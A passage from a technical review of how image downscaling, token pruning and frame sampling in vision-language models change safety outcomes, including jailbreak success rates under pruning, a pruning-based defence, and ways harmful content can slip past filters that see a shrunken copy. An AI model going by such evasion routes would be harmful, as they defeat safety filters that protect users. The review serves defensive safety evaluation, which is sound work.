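R_evidence is 1 if a separate image-text model finds the crop similar enough to one of the listed hazard terms. R_format is 1 if the crop passes that test and the tool call is written correctly, so the model can't earn it by zooming in on an empty wall. R_reasoning is 1 if a language model judges that the answer names a listed hazard and explains why it is dangerous. Removing the reasoning reward hurt accuracy most, and removing the format reward hurt it least.

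They held back a fifth of the images for testing, about 60 per domain, and compared several methods:

| Model and method | Chemical | Home | Industrial | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plain | 57.1% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 30.0% |
| Same, untrained zoom tool | 60.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 37.5% |
| Same, lists hazards before answering | 58.1% | 46.7% | 42.9% | 50.0% |
| Same, text-level safety alignment | 88.2% | 90.3% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
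| Same, trained zooming | 91.4% | 93.0% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| OpenAI o3, plain | 68.6% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| OpenAI o3, lists hazards before answering | 88.6% | 86.7% | 80.4% | 75.0% |

On industrial scenes, adding the tool without training raised accuracy by less than 4 points, while training with the tool raised it by nearly 69.

### Did the first view contain the hazards?

In Xu and colleagues' tests on industrial scenes, text-level alignment without any zooming gained 64 points, compared with 69 for trained zooming, a difference of about three test images. This seems to contradict their claim that text-level alignment cannot recover risks that are missing from the model's coarse first view. Taken at face value, the result means that most of the hazards were in the original tokens and the model wasn't using them.

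But the text-level method had an unfair advantage, because the prompt it uses to review the model's first answer, and correct it if necessary, includes the list of hazard terms for that image. If the model received this list during the test, as the description suggests, it was partly copying the answers. The 82.2% would then be almost no evidence of what the tokens contained.

The third row of the table is better evidence. The model first listed the hazards it could find in the image, then used its list to answer the question. Its accuracy on industrial scenes rose from 17.9% to 42.9% without a zoom tool, extra training or a list of correct hazards. A different prompt can't add anything to the image tokens. On chemical scenes, where the clue is often tiny print, the same change raised accuracy by only one point, as one would expect if more of those details were lost or too small to read.

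A model could also do well by guessing from the type of scene. A question about a faded label on a laboratory bottle strongly suggests that the contents are dangerous. One industrial question asks whether lifting without a spotter is fine, so a model can name the missing spotter as the hazard without using the picture. The judge scores the answers without seeing the image, so it can't detect a lucky guess.

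Hazard-free control images would expose this, but Xu and colleagues built every entry around a hazard and report no false-alarm rate. Other researchers have used such controls. *SAVeS* (2026) pairs one instruction with a safe and an unsafe image in each of 60 scenarios, so a model that always warns fails half of the cases. *HazardArena* (2026) reports that models judging a robot's task from text alone caught more hazards than they did with images but also raised more false alarms, a pattern that guessing would also produce. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) includes safe laboratories and uses a score that penalises false alarms. Models still found hazards better when prompted to describe the objects and their arrangement first, which makes it more likely that some of the improvement from listing hazards was real.

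The scoring also makes the plain model look more dangerous than it was. An answer counted as correct only if it explained the right hazard, so the model's 17.9% score is not the share of its answers that were safe. In all four published examples from before training, the model told the user not to go ahead, but three answers were too generic or named the wrong hazard, and the fourth mentioned an axe without explaining the danger.

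A fair test of the claim would involve training the same backbone on the same images without a zoom tool, withholding the hazard terms during testing, and including a matching harmless version of every image.

### Why zooming extends the reach of training

Zooming extends what safety training can achieve, because the backbone chooses the crop and the crop is new input. Even if two photographs first produce the same tokens, their crops can produce different ones, so training the backbone alone can bring in information that the first tokens lacked.

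If a crop of 1,000 × 750 pixels around the bottle in the laboratory photograph went through the 280-token procedure, its letters would be 18 pixels tall instead of 4.5. The crop has to come from the original file. Shi and colleagues prove that enlarging or marking up the image already sent adds no information, although enlarging it may help the model use the information already there.

Zooming is limited because the model must choose the rectangle from the coarse view. That crop covers one sixteenth of the photograph, so if the coarse view gives no clue to where the label is, a single zoom finds it about once in sixteen tries. A model can do much better by learning to zoom in on bottles, sockets and blades, because it then needs to recognise only the bottle, not the label. But if a hazard is on an object that looks unremarkable, the model has no reason to zoom in.

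Choosing the right region is hard even when the question names the target. When Ge and colleagues let the models pick their own regions in the most reduced images, the regions covered the target for only 19–62% of questions.

A system can avoid the choice by examining everything. Vohra and Xu cut large photographs into up to nine tiles and asked 601 questions about small objects. Tiling raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11 to 15 points. Letting the model choose one region scored at most 2.5 points below tiling, and sometimes above it, with about 40% of the image tokens. But the questions all indicated what to look for, whereas someone who asks how to tidy a bench wouldn't mention the nitric acid on it.

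A model's uncertainty can also be a reason to look again. Vohra and Xu examined questions that a model got right from tiles but wrong from the whole photograph. When shown the whole photograph, the Claude models answered that they could not tell or stated low confidence on more than 90% of these questions. The Gemini models did so on only 52–57% and gave confident wrong answers to the rest. For Claude, using tiles only after an unsure reply came within 1.4 points of always using them. But this works only if the model is asked about the detail. A model asked about something else may answer confidently and correctly without mentioning a hazard in the background.

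### When a smaller image helps

Lowering an image's resolution can help models recognise what is in it. *SemVink* introduced HC-Bench, a set of 112 generated scenes with words or objects hidden in their broad areas of light and dark. People can find them by squinting or stepping back. Eleven models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised at most 5.4% of the hidden words or objects in the full-size images when asked directly. After a program shrank the images to 32–128 pixels, the models' scores rose to 91–100%.

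Shrinking an image can't add information, so the hidden content must have been in the full-size images. Shrinking helps because it averages away the fine texture and leaves the large shapes. Peng and colleagues got a similar effect by blurring images. With the number of tokens held at 64, blurring raised the base model's reading score on hidden text from 29 to 67 out of 100.

Later attempts to repeat the near-perfect result on HC-Bench have fallen well short. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ControlTrace*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the Latin words, and Peng and colleagues tested newer commercial models on all 56 images with hidden text:

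| Model | Hidden text recognised at full size | After shrinking (best setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (*SemVink*) | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Liu and colleagues) | 3.6% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Peng and colleagues) | 5.4% | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Peng and colleagues) | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Peng and colleagues) | 1.8% | 12.5% |

Shrinking helped in every row, though newer models gained far less than the original result suggested. But *Now You See the Hate* (2026) reports that shrinking lowered the small Qwen2-VL-2B's score from 17.0% to 2.7%. The same model reached 98.2% when it received seven differently processed versions of each image, but an image counted as solved if any of the seven answers was right.

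Part of the gap may come from how *SemVink* scored answers. If a model failed the direct question, *SemVink* allowed a second question that contained the correct answer, such as whether a certain word was in the image. Every image in HC-Bench has hidden content, so the benchmark doesn't penalise a model for agreeing too readily. Scores near 100% are also surprising because two people who read the hidden text for Peng and colleagues averaged only 35.7%, even though they were allowed to squint.

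The problem also occurs outside artificial tests. Peng and colleagues collected 1,076 images from a working moderation system, mostly profile photographs with web addresses, contact details or slogans hidden in them. People scored 98.6 out of 100 at transcribing the hidden text. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.3 and Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, and shrinking the images improved neither score by more than a fraction of a point.

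Training helped, provided it changed the encoder. Peng and colleagues gave a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B a shrunken version of each image along with the correct text. They then trained a second copy, which saw only the original image, to match the frozen copy's predictions.

| Part trained | Reading score |
|---|---|
| None | 26.5 |
| Backbone only | 29.3 |
| Encoder only | 71.1 |
| Everything | 88.6 |

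Training only the backbone achieved almost nothing, even though people could read the text in the same images. The frozen encoder's tokens either lacked most of the detail or held it in a form that the backbone couldn't learn to read from about 5,900 training examples. Safety training that leaves the encoder frozen would probably leave the same blind spot. Training the whole model made no clear difference on artificial images with the hidden strokes largely destroyed. The fully trained model read 61.5% correctly and the untrained one 59.7%, a difference within chance.

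## Token pruning and merging, and their effect on refusals

Unlike resizing and pooling, which treat every part of a picture alike, pruning selects which tokens to keep, and these often include the harmful ones. In *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that standard pruning methods made LLaVA-1.5 fulfil more harmful requests, although its scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

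### Three ways to shorten the sequence

Pruning methods keep the K highest-scoring tokens and differ mainly in where the scores come from. TRIM and SparseVLM favour tokens that relate to the user's text, while other methods use only the image. *LLaVA-PruMerge* (Shang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) keeps the patches that receive unusually high attention from the encoder's class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole picture. This method keeps more tokens for a screen full of text than for a billboard against a blue sky.

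A token's score can depend on its position as well as its content. In a backbone, each token attends only to earlier ones, so the first image tokens can receive attention from more tokens than the last. In *PACT*, Dhouib, Vanier and colleagues (2025) show that ranking tokens by average attention deletes tokens from the end of the image more often as a result. They also warn that a text-guided method may delete tokens that a later question in the same conversation needs. Rankings can also be unstable, and Zhang and colleagues exploit this to cause failures that appear only when compression is on.

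PACT's own score avoids both attention totals and the user's text. The attention one token gives another depends on how well the first token's "query" vector matches the second's "key" vector. PACT averages the queries of all image tokens into one vector, Q, and gives token i the score

sᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖ · softmax(kᵢ · Q)

averaged over the attention heads. Here kᵢ is the token's key, and ‖hᵢ‖ is the length of its internal vector.

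*Token Merging* (2022) introduced a fast way to merge similar tokens in image classifiers, with five steps in each layer:

1. Deal the tokens alternately into two sets, A and B.
2. Link each token in A to the most similar token in B, comparing their keys.
3. Keep only the r most similar links.
4. Replace linked tokens with their average, weighted by the number of patches each one already represents.
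5. Put the two sets back together.

When a token v₁ that represents three patches merges with a token v₂ that represents one, the result is (3v₁ + v₂)/4. With r = 8, merging removed 98% of the tokens in a 24-layer classifier and lowered its accuracy only from 86.0% to 84.3%. Pruning the same number of tokens by attention score lowered accuracy to 79.5%.

Merged tokens would normally get too little attention. A token's attention weight is proportional to exp(a), where a measures the match between query and key. Four identical tokens have a combined weight of 4·exp(a), but the one token that replaces them has only exp(a). *Token Merging* therefore adds the logarithm of the token's size s to the match:

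exp(a + log s) = s · exp(a)

The merged token then has the same weight as s separate copies. This weighting raised one classifier's accuracy from 82.2% to 83.5%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of another whose pre-training had already involved removing tokens. Dhouib and colleagues use the same term for image tokens inside a backbone. In their tests of usefulness, it helped most when they removed a large share of the tokens. They did not test safety.

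Resamplers, such as the one in Idefics2, use learned queries. In the simplest version, each new token is a weighted average of all N patch vectors:

z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_N·v_N

The weights add up to 1 and depend on how well each patch matches a query learned in training. In *Matryoshka Query Transformer for Large Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Dou and colleagues (2024) trained MQT-LLaVA with up to 256 such queries. Each training step used only the first m queries, with m chosen at random, so a user can later choose any number of queries up to 256.

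*LLaVA-Mini* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reduces 576 image tokens to one. Before this compression, the model runs four extra layers in which the text tokens take in information from all 576 image tokens, so removing 99.8% of the image tokens removes a much smaller share of the information about the image. Without those layers, accuracy on a test of questions about images fell from 77.6% to 72.4%.

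### Attack success on LLaVA-1.5

Wang and colleagues tested eight methods on three sets of harmful requests. MM-SafetyBench covers 13 kinds of risk, using generated pictures and pictures of text. In FigStep, the harmful instruction is written in the picture. JailBreakV-28K combines images with text prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table shows the average attack success rate on the three sets and the average score on four tests of usefulness.

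| Method | Image tokens removed | Attack success rate | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, all tokens | 0% | 54.0% | 64.5 |
| Random pruning | 75% | 52.7% | 63.0 |
| TRIM (text-guided) | 75% | 62.3% | 63.8 |
| FitPrune (text-guided) | 75% | 63.1% | 64.3 |
| SparseVLM (text-guided) | 75% | 62.7% | 61.8 |
| HiPrune (image only) | 75% | 59.8% | 63.3 |
| PruMerge (image only) | 75% | 61.9% | 61.1 |
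| FasterVLM (image only) | 75% | 63.2% | 64.3 |
| MQT-LLaVA (learned queries) | 99.3% | 46.8% | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini (learned queries) | 99.8% | 32.0% | 64.6 |

All six scored methods raised the attack success rate by 6 to 9 points. Random pruning removed just as many tokens without raising it, so the increase must come from which tokens the methods remove, not how many.

Attack success rose more on benchmarks that put more of the harmful content in the image. For the five scored methods with separate results, the average increase was 10.4 percentage points on MM-SafetyBench and 9.2 on FigStep, but only 4.6 on JailBreakV-28K, which relies more on the text. With TRIM, the success rate on FigStep's 500 requests rose from 51.6% to 62.2%, or 53 more successful attacks.

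*Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that random pruning and simple pooling beat carefully designed methods on nearly two thirds of benchmarks. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (2026) finds that methods based on attention and those based on variety reach similar accuracy while keeping largely different tokens, so a method's accuracy reveals little about which parts of a picture it keeps.

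### Why the query-based models look safer

Wang and colleagues suggest that MQT-LLaVA and LLaVA-Mini are safer because their queries blend harmful and harmless parts of the image, which keeps attention balanced. But both models also had their own training, so comparing them with LLaVA-1.5 doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

Some attacks on MQT-LLaVA may also fail just because the model gets too little information from the image. Removing 99.3% of 576 tokens leaves four. Hu and colleagues report that with four tokens, the model scored 20.2 on MM-Vet, a test of varied visual skills, compared with 30.5 for LLaVA-1.5. On LLaVA-Bench, which tests open-ended answers about images, the scores were 44.3 and 63.4. A model that can't read a harmful instruction in an image can't follow it, and the attack counts as failed.

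Wang and colleagues' own results for random pruning on MM-SafetyBench show the same effect:

| Tokens removed at random | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59.4% |
| 50% | 60.1% |
| 80% | 55.6% |
| 90% | 52.2% |
| 95% | 43.7% |
| 99% | 34.9% |

Removing 99% of the tokens leaves the model with about six, which has almost certainly made it less able to detect the harm rather than more careful about it.

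Poor vision is a weaker explanation for LLaVA-Mini, which scored 57.0% on reading text in photographs, close to LLaVA-1.5's 58.2%. But its developers retrained the backbone. They built one version on Vicuna, LLaVA-1.5's language model, and another on the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They link publicly to the Llama version, but Wang and colleagues do not specify which version they tested. If they tested the Llama version, some or all of the 22-point difference could come from Llama's own safety training.

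MQT-LLaVA would allow a much cleaner test because the same weights work with 4 or 256 visual tokens. With 256, it performs about as well as LLaVA-1.5. Measuring its attack success rate at both settings would separate the effect of compression from that of training.

### How deleting the background shifts attention

Wang and colleagues explain the rise under scored pruning by what happens to the background. Scored methods mostly delete background tokens, which are usually harmless, and keep the objects and text in the foreground, where the harm tends to be. Attention weights must add up to 1, so the surviving tokens take over the share of the deleted ones. If S is the total weight of the harmful image tokens before this scaling and N that of the harmless ones, the harmful share of the image's attention is

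ρ = S/(S + N)

Deleting background tokens reduces N and leaves S alone, so ρ rises.

Suppose an image has 100 equally weighted tokens and 4 of them are harmful, a share of 4%. If a scored method deletes 75 background tokens, the 4 harmful tokens make up 16% of the remaining 25. Pruning the same number at random keeps one harmful token on average, so the average share stays at about 4%, but in 31% of cases it deletes all four harmful tokens.

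Merging can produce the same imbalance as pruning. If a system merges the 96 background tokens into 21 and ignores how many original tokens each one represents, the harmful share is again 4 out of 25, or 16%. With the log-size term, the 21 merged tokens keep a combined weight of 96 and the share returns to 4%. This assumes that the merged tokens had nearly identical keys and that no harmful token merged with the background.

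PruMerge shows why the size term could matter. Shang and colleagues choose which tokens to keep, then merge the deleted ones into similar surviving tokens by a weighted sum, but their method has no size term. Some background content therefore survives without the attention it had before. The attack success rate with PruMerge was still 61.9%, as expected if the attention explanation is right.

Wang and colleagues leave the user's text out of this calculation and argue that including it would not change the conclusion. But it makes the effect smaller and changes the picture for random pruning. Suppose the text has the same total weight as the 100 image tokens:

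| Treatment of the image tokens | Harmful share of image attention | Harmful share of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 100 | 4% | 2% |
| Delete 75 background tokens | 16% | 3.2% |
| Delete 75 at random (approximate average) | 4% | 0.8% |
| Merge background into 21 tokens, no size term | 16% | 3.2% |
| Merge background into 21 tokens, with size term | 4% | 2% |
| Delete 75 background tokens, multiply the rest by 4 | 16% | 8% |

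Scored pruning raises the harmful tokens' share of all attention by a factor of 1.6, not 4. Random pruning cuts that share by more than half, yet attack success barely changes at that pruning rate. So if attention is the cause, the balance of attention within the image seems to matter more than the harmful tokens' share of the total.

The last row shows Jiang and colleagues' correction for pruning, which in this example gives the harmful tokens four times their original share. The log-size term avoids this because it adds weight only to tokens that stand for several others. Neither group tested how its correction affects refusals.

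### Evidence for the explanation

Wang and colleagues measure how concentrated attention is by its entropy over the image tokens, which is higher when attention is spread more widely. The entropy was 3.39 with all tokens, 3.20 after random pruning, and between 2.21 and 2.79 for the scored methods. If they used natural logarithms, 3.39 corresponds to attention spread equally over about 30 tokens, and TRIM's 2.31 to about 10.

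So the methods with lower entropy had higher attack success as a group. But the pattern is weak among the six scored methods. FasterVLM had the second-highest entropy and the highest attack success rate. *Fit and Prune* (2024) introduced FitPrune to keep attention patterns similar before and after pruning, but FitPrune had the lowest entropy of all.

Entropy also doesn't measure how much attention goes to harmful tokens. TRIM deletes 432 of the 576 tokens. If the deleted tokens received only a sixth of the attention on the image, spread evenly among them, deleting them could account for the whole fall in entropy. The harmful tokens' share would rise from 4% to just under 5%.

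In an experiment on TRIM, Wang and colleagues directly changed how concentrated the weights were by dividing the image tokens' attention scores by a temperature τ before turning them into weights. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 7.4 times the weight of the second at τ = 1, but only 2.9 times at τ = 1.9. As they lowered τ from 1.9 to 1, entropy fell from 2.8 to 2.3 and the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench rose from 58% to 65%.

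This experiment is better evidence than the comparison between methods, because the model and the surviving tokens stayed the same. But flattening attention may also have made the model worse at using the image. TRIM normally scores 69% on ScienceQA, a test of school science questions, and some of the flatter settings lowered that by up to nine points, to 60%. That is a large drop for this test, on which MQT-LLaVA loses less than three points when it goes from 256 image tokens to 2.

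Wang and colleagues also removed regions of the image. Removing the foreground lowered the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 59.4% to 50.0%, which suggests that some of the harmful content was there. Removing the background raised the rate to 65.9%, but this figure and the ScienceQA figure for background removal are identical to TRIM's, so they don't seem to provide separate evidence.

The background may not always be harmless either. *SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the pruning study, looked for tokens whose internal vectors differ most from those of a safety instruction. On MM-SafetyBench, only 0.62% of LLaVA-1.5's tokens passed the threshold. In one violent scene, these tokens covered armed figures and smoke, but also several parts of the background.

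Pruning can even make a model safer if the score selects different tokens to remove. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, delete image tokens that lie far from the vectors the model uses for language. They report that this improves defence against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, by an average of 13.29%.

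### Safety-Aware Pruning

Wang and colleagues used their explanation to design a correction, Safety-Aware Pruning, that requires no training. It runs after an ordinary pruning method and has three steps:

1. **Find suspicious tokens.** Multiply the attention each surviving token receives from the user's text by its distance from a "safe" vector, which comes from running an instruction such as "Please answer this question safely and accurately" through the model. Mark the ten highest-scoring tokens.
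2. **Restore some background.** Pick deleted tokens at random and swap them for the lowest-scoring survivors, replacing a tenth of the tokens. The total stays the same.
3. **Move attention.** Take 60% of the attention away from the marked tokens and divide it equally among the restored ones.

In the 100-token example, this would cut the four harmful tokens' share from 16% to 6.4% if the first step found all of them.

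Across five pruning methods, the TRIM correction lowered average attack success from 60–63% to 45–50% and changed usefulness by less than 1.5 points. An answer took 57 milliseconds with pruning and TRIM, 56 with pruning alone, and 94 without pruning. An external safety filter achieved similar protection but took 160 milliseconds.

The method lowered attack success below the unpruned model's 54.0%, so it does more than undo the damage from pruning. Most of the benefit comes from moving attention. On MM-SafetyBench, the attack success rate with TRIM was 65.9%. Restoring tokens alone reduced it to 63.9%, moving attention alone to 53.6%, and doing both to 52.8%.

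Restoring tokens tests more directly whether the background protects the model. Restoring only about 14 of the 432 deleted tokens undid 2 of the 6.5 points that pruning had added. This fits the explanation, but the effect is small. Moving attention away from suspicious tokens might help any model, pruned or not, so its success is weaker evidence of why pruning caused harm.

The method marks ten tokens in every image, harmless or not. Marking 30 lowered TRIM's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, from 66.9 to 59.0. The usefulness tests also don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

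A version that also moves attention away from suspicious words in the user's text reduced the attack success rate with FasterVLM on MM-SafetyBench from 72.0% to 10.3%. Wang and colleagues report only safety results for this version. A model that pays less attention to the user's words may also follow harmless instructions less well.

### Fewer refusals, or better reading?

All the pruning results come from one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which dates from 2023 and had weak safety behaviour even before pruning. *MMAligner* reports that LLaVA refused fewer than 5% of harmful requests with images from MM-SafetyBench. Qwen2.5-VL refused about 80% of text-only harmful requests and just under half of those with images.

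In Wang and colleagues' test, about 41% of attacks on the unpruned LLaVA model failed on MM-SafetyBench. If the model refused as rarely there as in the *MMAligner* test, most of these attacks failed because its answers contained nothing harmful, not because it refused. In that case, scored pruning may have raised attack success by focusing the model on the picture's instruction, so that it followed the instruction more closely. Wang and colleagues describe these attacks as a form of following visual instructions.

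Counting refusals separately from harmless answers would show whether pruning reduces refusals. A model such as Qwen2.5-VL would be better to test, because it refuses often enough for a drop to show. Until someone runs that test, the results are good evidence that pruning changes how often LLaVA-1.5 gives harmful answers, but weak evidence that pruning disables refusals or that current models behave the same way.

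Under either explanation, the additional harmful answers did not come from lost information, because in FigStep the model can carry out the instruction only if the surviving tokens still contain it. These are therefore reweighted cases, in which compression changes the model's behaviour without hiding the harmful content. Safety training of the backbone could in principle correct this, but training with all the tokens might not be enough, because the model would never be trained to refuse under the balance that compression creates.

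## When the tested model and the deployed model see different inputs

Safety testing can have the same gap as safety training, because the deployed model may receive different tokens from the tested model even when their weights are identical. A developer may test a model with all its image tokens and then deploy it with pruning, or test it on small pictures and then deploy it in a service that shrinks large photographs.

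If the test processes an input x with T_a and deployment processes it with T_b, the test measures the model's behaviour on T_a(x), while users get its behaviour on T_b(x). T_a and T_b can differ in image resolution, frame rate or retention rate, and the developer may not know that anything has changed.

### One photograph at eight settings

The photograph of a laboratory bench described earlier measures 4,000 × 3,000 pixels and includes a warning label with letters 20 pixels tall. Their height when they reach the model depends on the service, the model and the setting.

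OpenAI lets developers choose a "detail" level for each image, and the limits for each level differ between models. Anthropic's *Vision* lists two tiers that depend only on the model. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens per image, and all others accept 1,568. Both companies publish their resizing rules, which give these results:

| Model and setting | Photograph after resizing | Letter height |
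|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low | 2,048 × 1,536 | 10 pixels |
| GPT-5.4, high (default) | about 1,830 × 1,370 | 9 pixels |
| GPT-5.5, original (default) | about 3,670 × 2,750 | 18 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 512 × 384 | 2.6 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | about 1,830 × 1,370 | 9 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, original (default) | 4,000 × 3,000 | 20 pixels |
| Claude before 4.7 | about 1,270 × 950 | 6 pixels |
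| Claude 4.7 and later | about 2,210 × 1,660 | 11 pixels |

Upgrading the model can change the input even if nothing else changes. A program that doesn't set the detail level gets the default, which was "high" for GPT-5.4 and has been "original" since GPT-5.5. If the program upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, the letters in its images reach the model 20 pixels tall instead of 9.

A program that requests "low" gets much worse results. On GPT-5.4, "low" allows more patches than "high", so the letters are 10 pixels tall. On GPT-6 Astra they are 2.6 pixels tall, which is probably too small to read. The newer model may be safer in every test that uses text or small pictures and still miss this label.

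If a program automatically retries rejected images at a lower detail setting, the largest images lose the most detail. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6,000 × 6,000 image needs 35,344 patches on GPT-5.6 at "original", so the service rejects it. At "high", the service shrinks the same image to 2,500 patches, or 1,600 × 1,600 pixels.

Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* warns that switching to a model in the other tier can "quietly reintroduce" resizing. Developers can avoid this by marking an image so the service returns an error instead of shrinking it. They can't do the same for PDFs, whose pages Anthropic converts to images at sizes developers don't control.

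Checking an image's longest side isn't enough either. A scanned A4 page of 1,075 × 1,520 pixels is within the older models' limit of 1,568 pixels per side, but it needs 2,145 tokens, so the service shrinks it to 924 × 1,307.

### Frame rates and soundtracks

For Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, Google's *Media resolution* lists a default budget of 1,120 tokens for a still image and 70 for a video frame. A moderator who pauses a video, saves the frame and submits it as a picture therefore gives the model 16 times as many tokens for the same scene. The model may detect a weapon in the saved picture that it missed in the video.

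Developers can raise the budget to 280 tokens per frame and change the frame rate, which Google sets at one frame per second by default. At one frame every two seconds, a one-second harmful clip has a 50% chance of falling between sampled frames, compared with zero at the default rate.

Google's two guides list different figures for some of the budgets. At medium resolution, the media guide lists 70 tokens per frame, while the video guide lists 258 for every setting except low. An hour of video at one frame per second would use 252,000 tokens by the first figure and 928,800 by the second. The video guide may partly describe older models. Developers can find the real figure in the token counts the service reports for their requests.

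The soundtrack also gets a fixed number of tokens per second, 25 according to one guide and 32 according to the other. Google reduces the audio to a single channel at 1 kilobit per second, and changing the image resolution does not affect it.

*Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a mode in which some recent Gemini models search a video and load only the frames, sound or transcript needed to answer the user's question. Google reports that this mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens and improves accuracy by up to 7%. The model can also examine a suspicious moment at a higher frame rate, so it could catch harmful content that sampling one frame per second would miss.

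In this mode, the input depends on the question, as it does with query-guided sampling. If a tester asks whether a video contains violence, the result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a user asks only for a recipe. Google plans to bring this mode to the Gemini app and YouTube, so tests at the default one frame per second won't cover what users of those products get.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra take only text and images as input, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and Roboflow. An application that uses them to check videos has to extract frames and transcribe speech itself, so two companies can use the same model for the same job and give it very different inputs. The model's developer can't test every combination of frame extraction and transcription methods in advance.

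### The settings behind a published result

A published safety score is hard to apply to a particular product if the developer doesn't report the input settings. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responded safely in tests with disallowed requests that combine text and images, but not the detail level or the image size.

This omission might not matter if all the test images were 512 × 512 pixels or smaller, because GPT-6 Astra receives such images unchanged at every detail level, so the results would be the same at each. But those results would be little evidence about large photographs. The laboratory photograph takes up 192 patches at "low" and 11,750 at "original", a 61-fold difference.

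The tests also measure how the model responds to requests it should not fulfil, but not whether it notices a hazard the user hasn't mentioned. Small details are most likely to decide the outcome when the model has to notice the hazard itself.

### When the reviewer and the filter get other copies

Many services check an image before the main model processes it. OpenAI says ChatGPT Images 2.0 has separate classifiers meant to block harmful input images before they reach the image generator. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a safety system built on the same foundations. Human reviewers may later open the original file. Nothing guarantees that the classifiers, the generator and the reviewers receive the same version of the image.

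Suppose a filter shrinks every image to 336 pixels wide, the width that LLaVA-1.5 takes. The letters in the laboratory photograph would then be less than 2 pixels tall. If they gave a harmful instruction instead of a warning, the filter couldn't read it, but GPT-6 Astra at its default setting would receive it at full size, and its safety training would be the only protection left.

The main model can also receive less than the reviewer sees. Anthropic states that Claude uses only the first frame of an animation and does not receive an image file's metadata. If an animation opens with a harmless frame and then shows an assault, a reviewer who watches it might conclude that Claude ignored the violence, when Claude received only the first frame.

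This mismatch can also spoil training data. Suppose annotators see the full photograph and write a warning about nitric acid, but the model trains on a copy 512 pixels wide in which nobody could read the label. Training then rewards the model for naming a chemical it has no evidence of. The model could learn to guess hazards from the type of scene, which would make its warnings less reliable.

People can also exploit these differences deliberately, with images that seem harmless until downscaling or token compression changes what the model receives.

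### Running each input twice

A compression-specific failure is an input that a model answers correctly with all tokens and wrongly after compression. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the term for deliberately altered images, and includes only images that the model answered correctly before the alteration, both with and without compression. The same comparison also works for ordinary inputs.

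The test runs every input twice with the same weights and the same question, changing only the compression. Let c(x) be 1 if the answer to input x is correct with all tokens and 0 if it is wrong, and let c_K(x) be the same for K tokens. Over a set S of test inputs, the rate of compression-specific failures is

(1/|S|) · Σ c(x) · [1 − c_K(x)]

Comparing two average scores can hide these failures completely. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 harmful requests, with these results:

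| | Refused after compression | Fulfilled after compression |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused with all tokens** | 850 | 50 |
| **Fulfilled with all tokens** | 50 | 50 |

With compression, the model fulfilled 50 requests that it had refused with all tokens and refused 50 that it had fulfilled, so the attack success rate stayed at 10%. If the newly fulfilled requests involve small print and the newly refused ones involve something less dangerous, the compressed system is worse despite its identical score.

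Some of these changes may be due to chance. The developer can estimate how many by running the uncompressed model twice. If 45 requests change from refused to fulfilled between two identical runs, compression probably explains only about 5 of the 50.

Even a model that receives all 576 tokens from a shrunken photograph is missing some of the original detail. If resizing erased the warning label, the model will miss it with or without pruning, so this won't be counted as a compression-specific failure in the paired test. Detecting it requires a second comparison between the shrunken photograph and the original or a crop of it.

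### Why a small change can remove the wrong token

Pruning has a sharp cutoff. Suppose a system keeps the 64 highest-scoring tokens, and the 64th and 65th have scores of 0.0101 and 0.0100. A 2% change in either score can swap their ranks. The swap changes which of the two tokens reaches the rest of the model, whereas without pruning it would make no difference because the model would receive both.

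Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding random noise to images. They asked LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL questions from POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture. Noise lowered performance more when they pruned tokens at the second layer of the backbone than when they didn't prune, and the difference grew as they reduced the share of tokens kept towards 10%.

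The noise could have damaged the surviving tokens or changed which tokens survived. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues kept the noisy image but made the system choose tokens by their ranking in the clean image. Performance recovered to nearly its level on clean images. So those tokens were still usable despite the noise, and most of the harm came from choosing different ones.

A test result for one copy of a photograph may therefore not hold for a nearly identical copy. Zhang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. They allowed the noise to change each pixel by up to 16 or 32 of 255 brightness levels, while saving a photograph again at high quality usually changes the pixels less.

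Li and colleagues tested the effect of token choice more directly. They collected altered images for which LLaVA-1.5 answered a question correctly with all tokens but incorrectly after pruning. They then swapped some of the kept tokens for deleted ones and asked the question again. The image and the number of tokens stayed the same, so only the choice of tokens could affect the answer.

These are the shares of failures that they repaired by swapping 7.5% of the kept tokens, averaged over budgets of 32 to 192 tokens:

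| How they chose the swap | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| At random | 17.4% |
| Removed the kept tokens that least supported the right answer | 28.0% |
| Restored the deleted tokens that most supported the right answer | 33.4% |
| Both | 42.0% |

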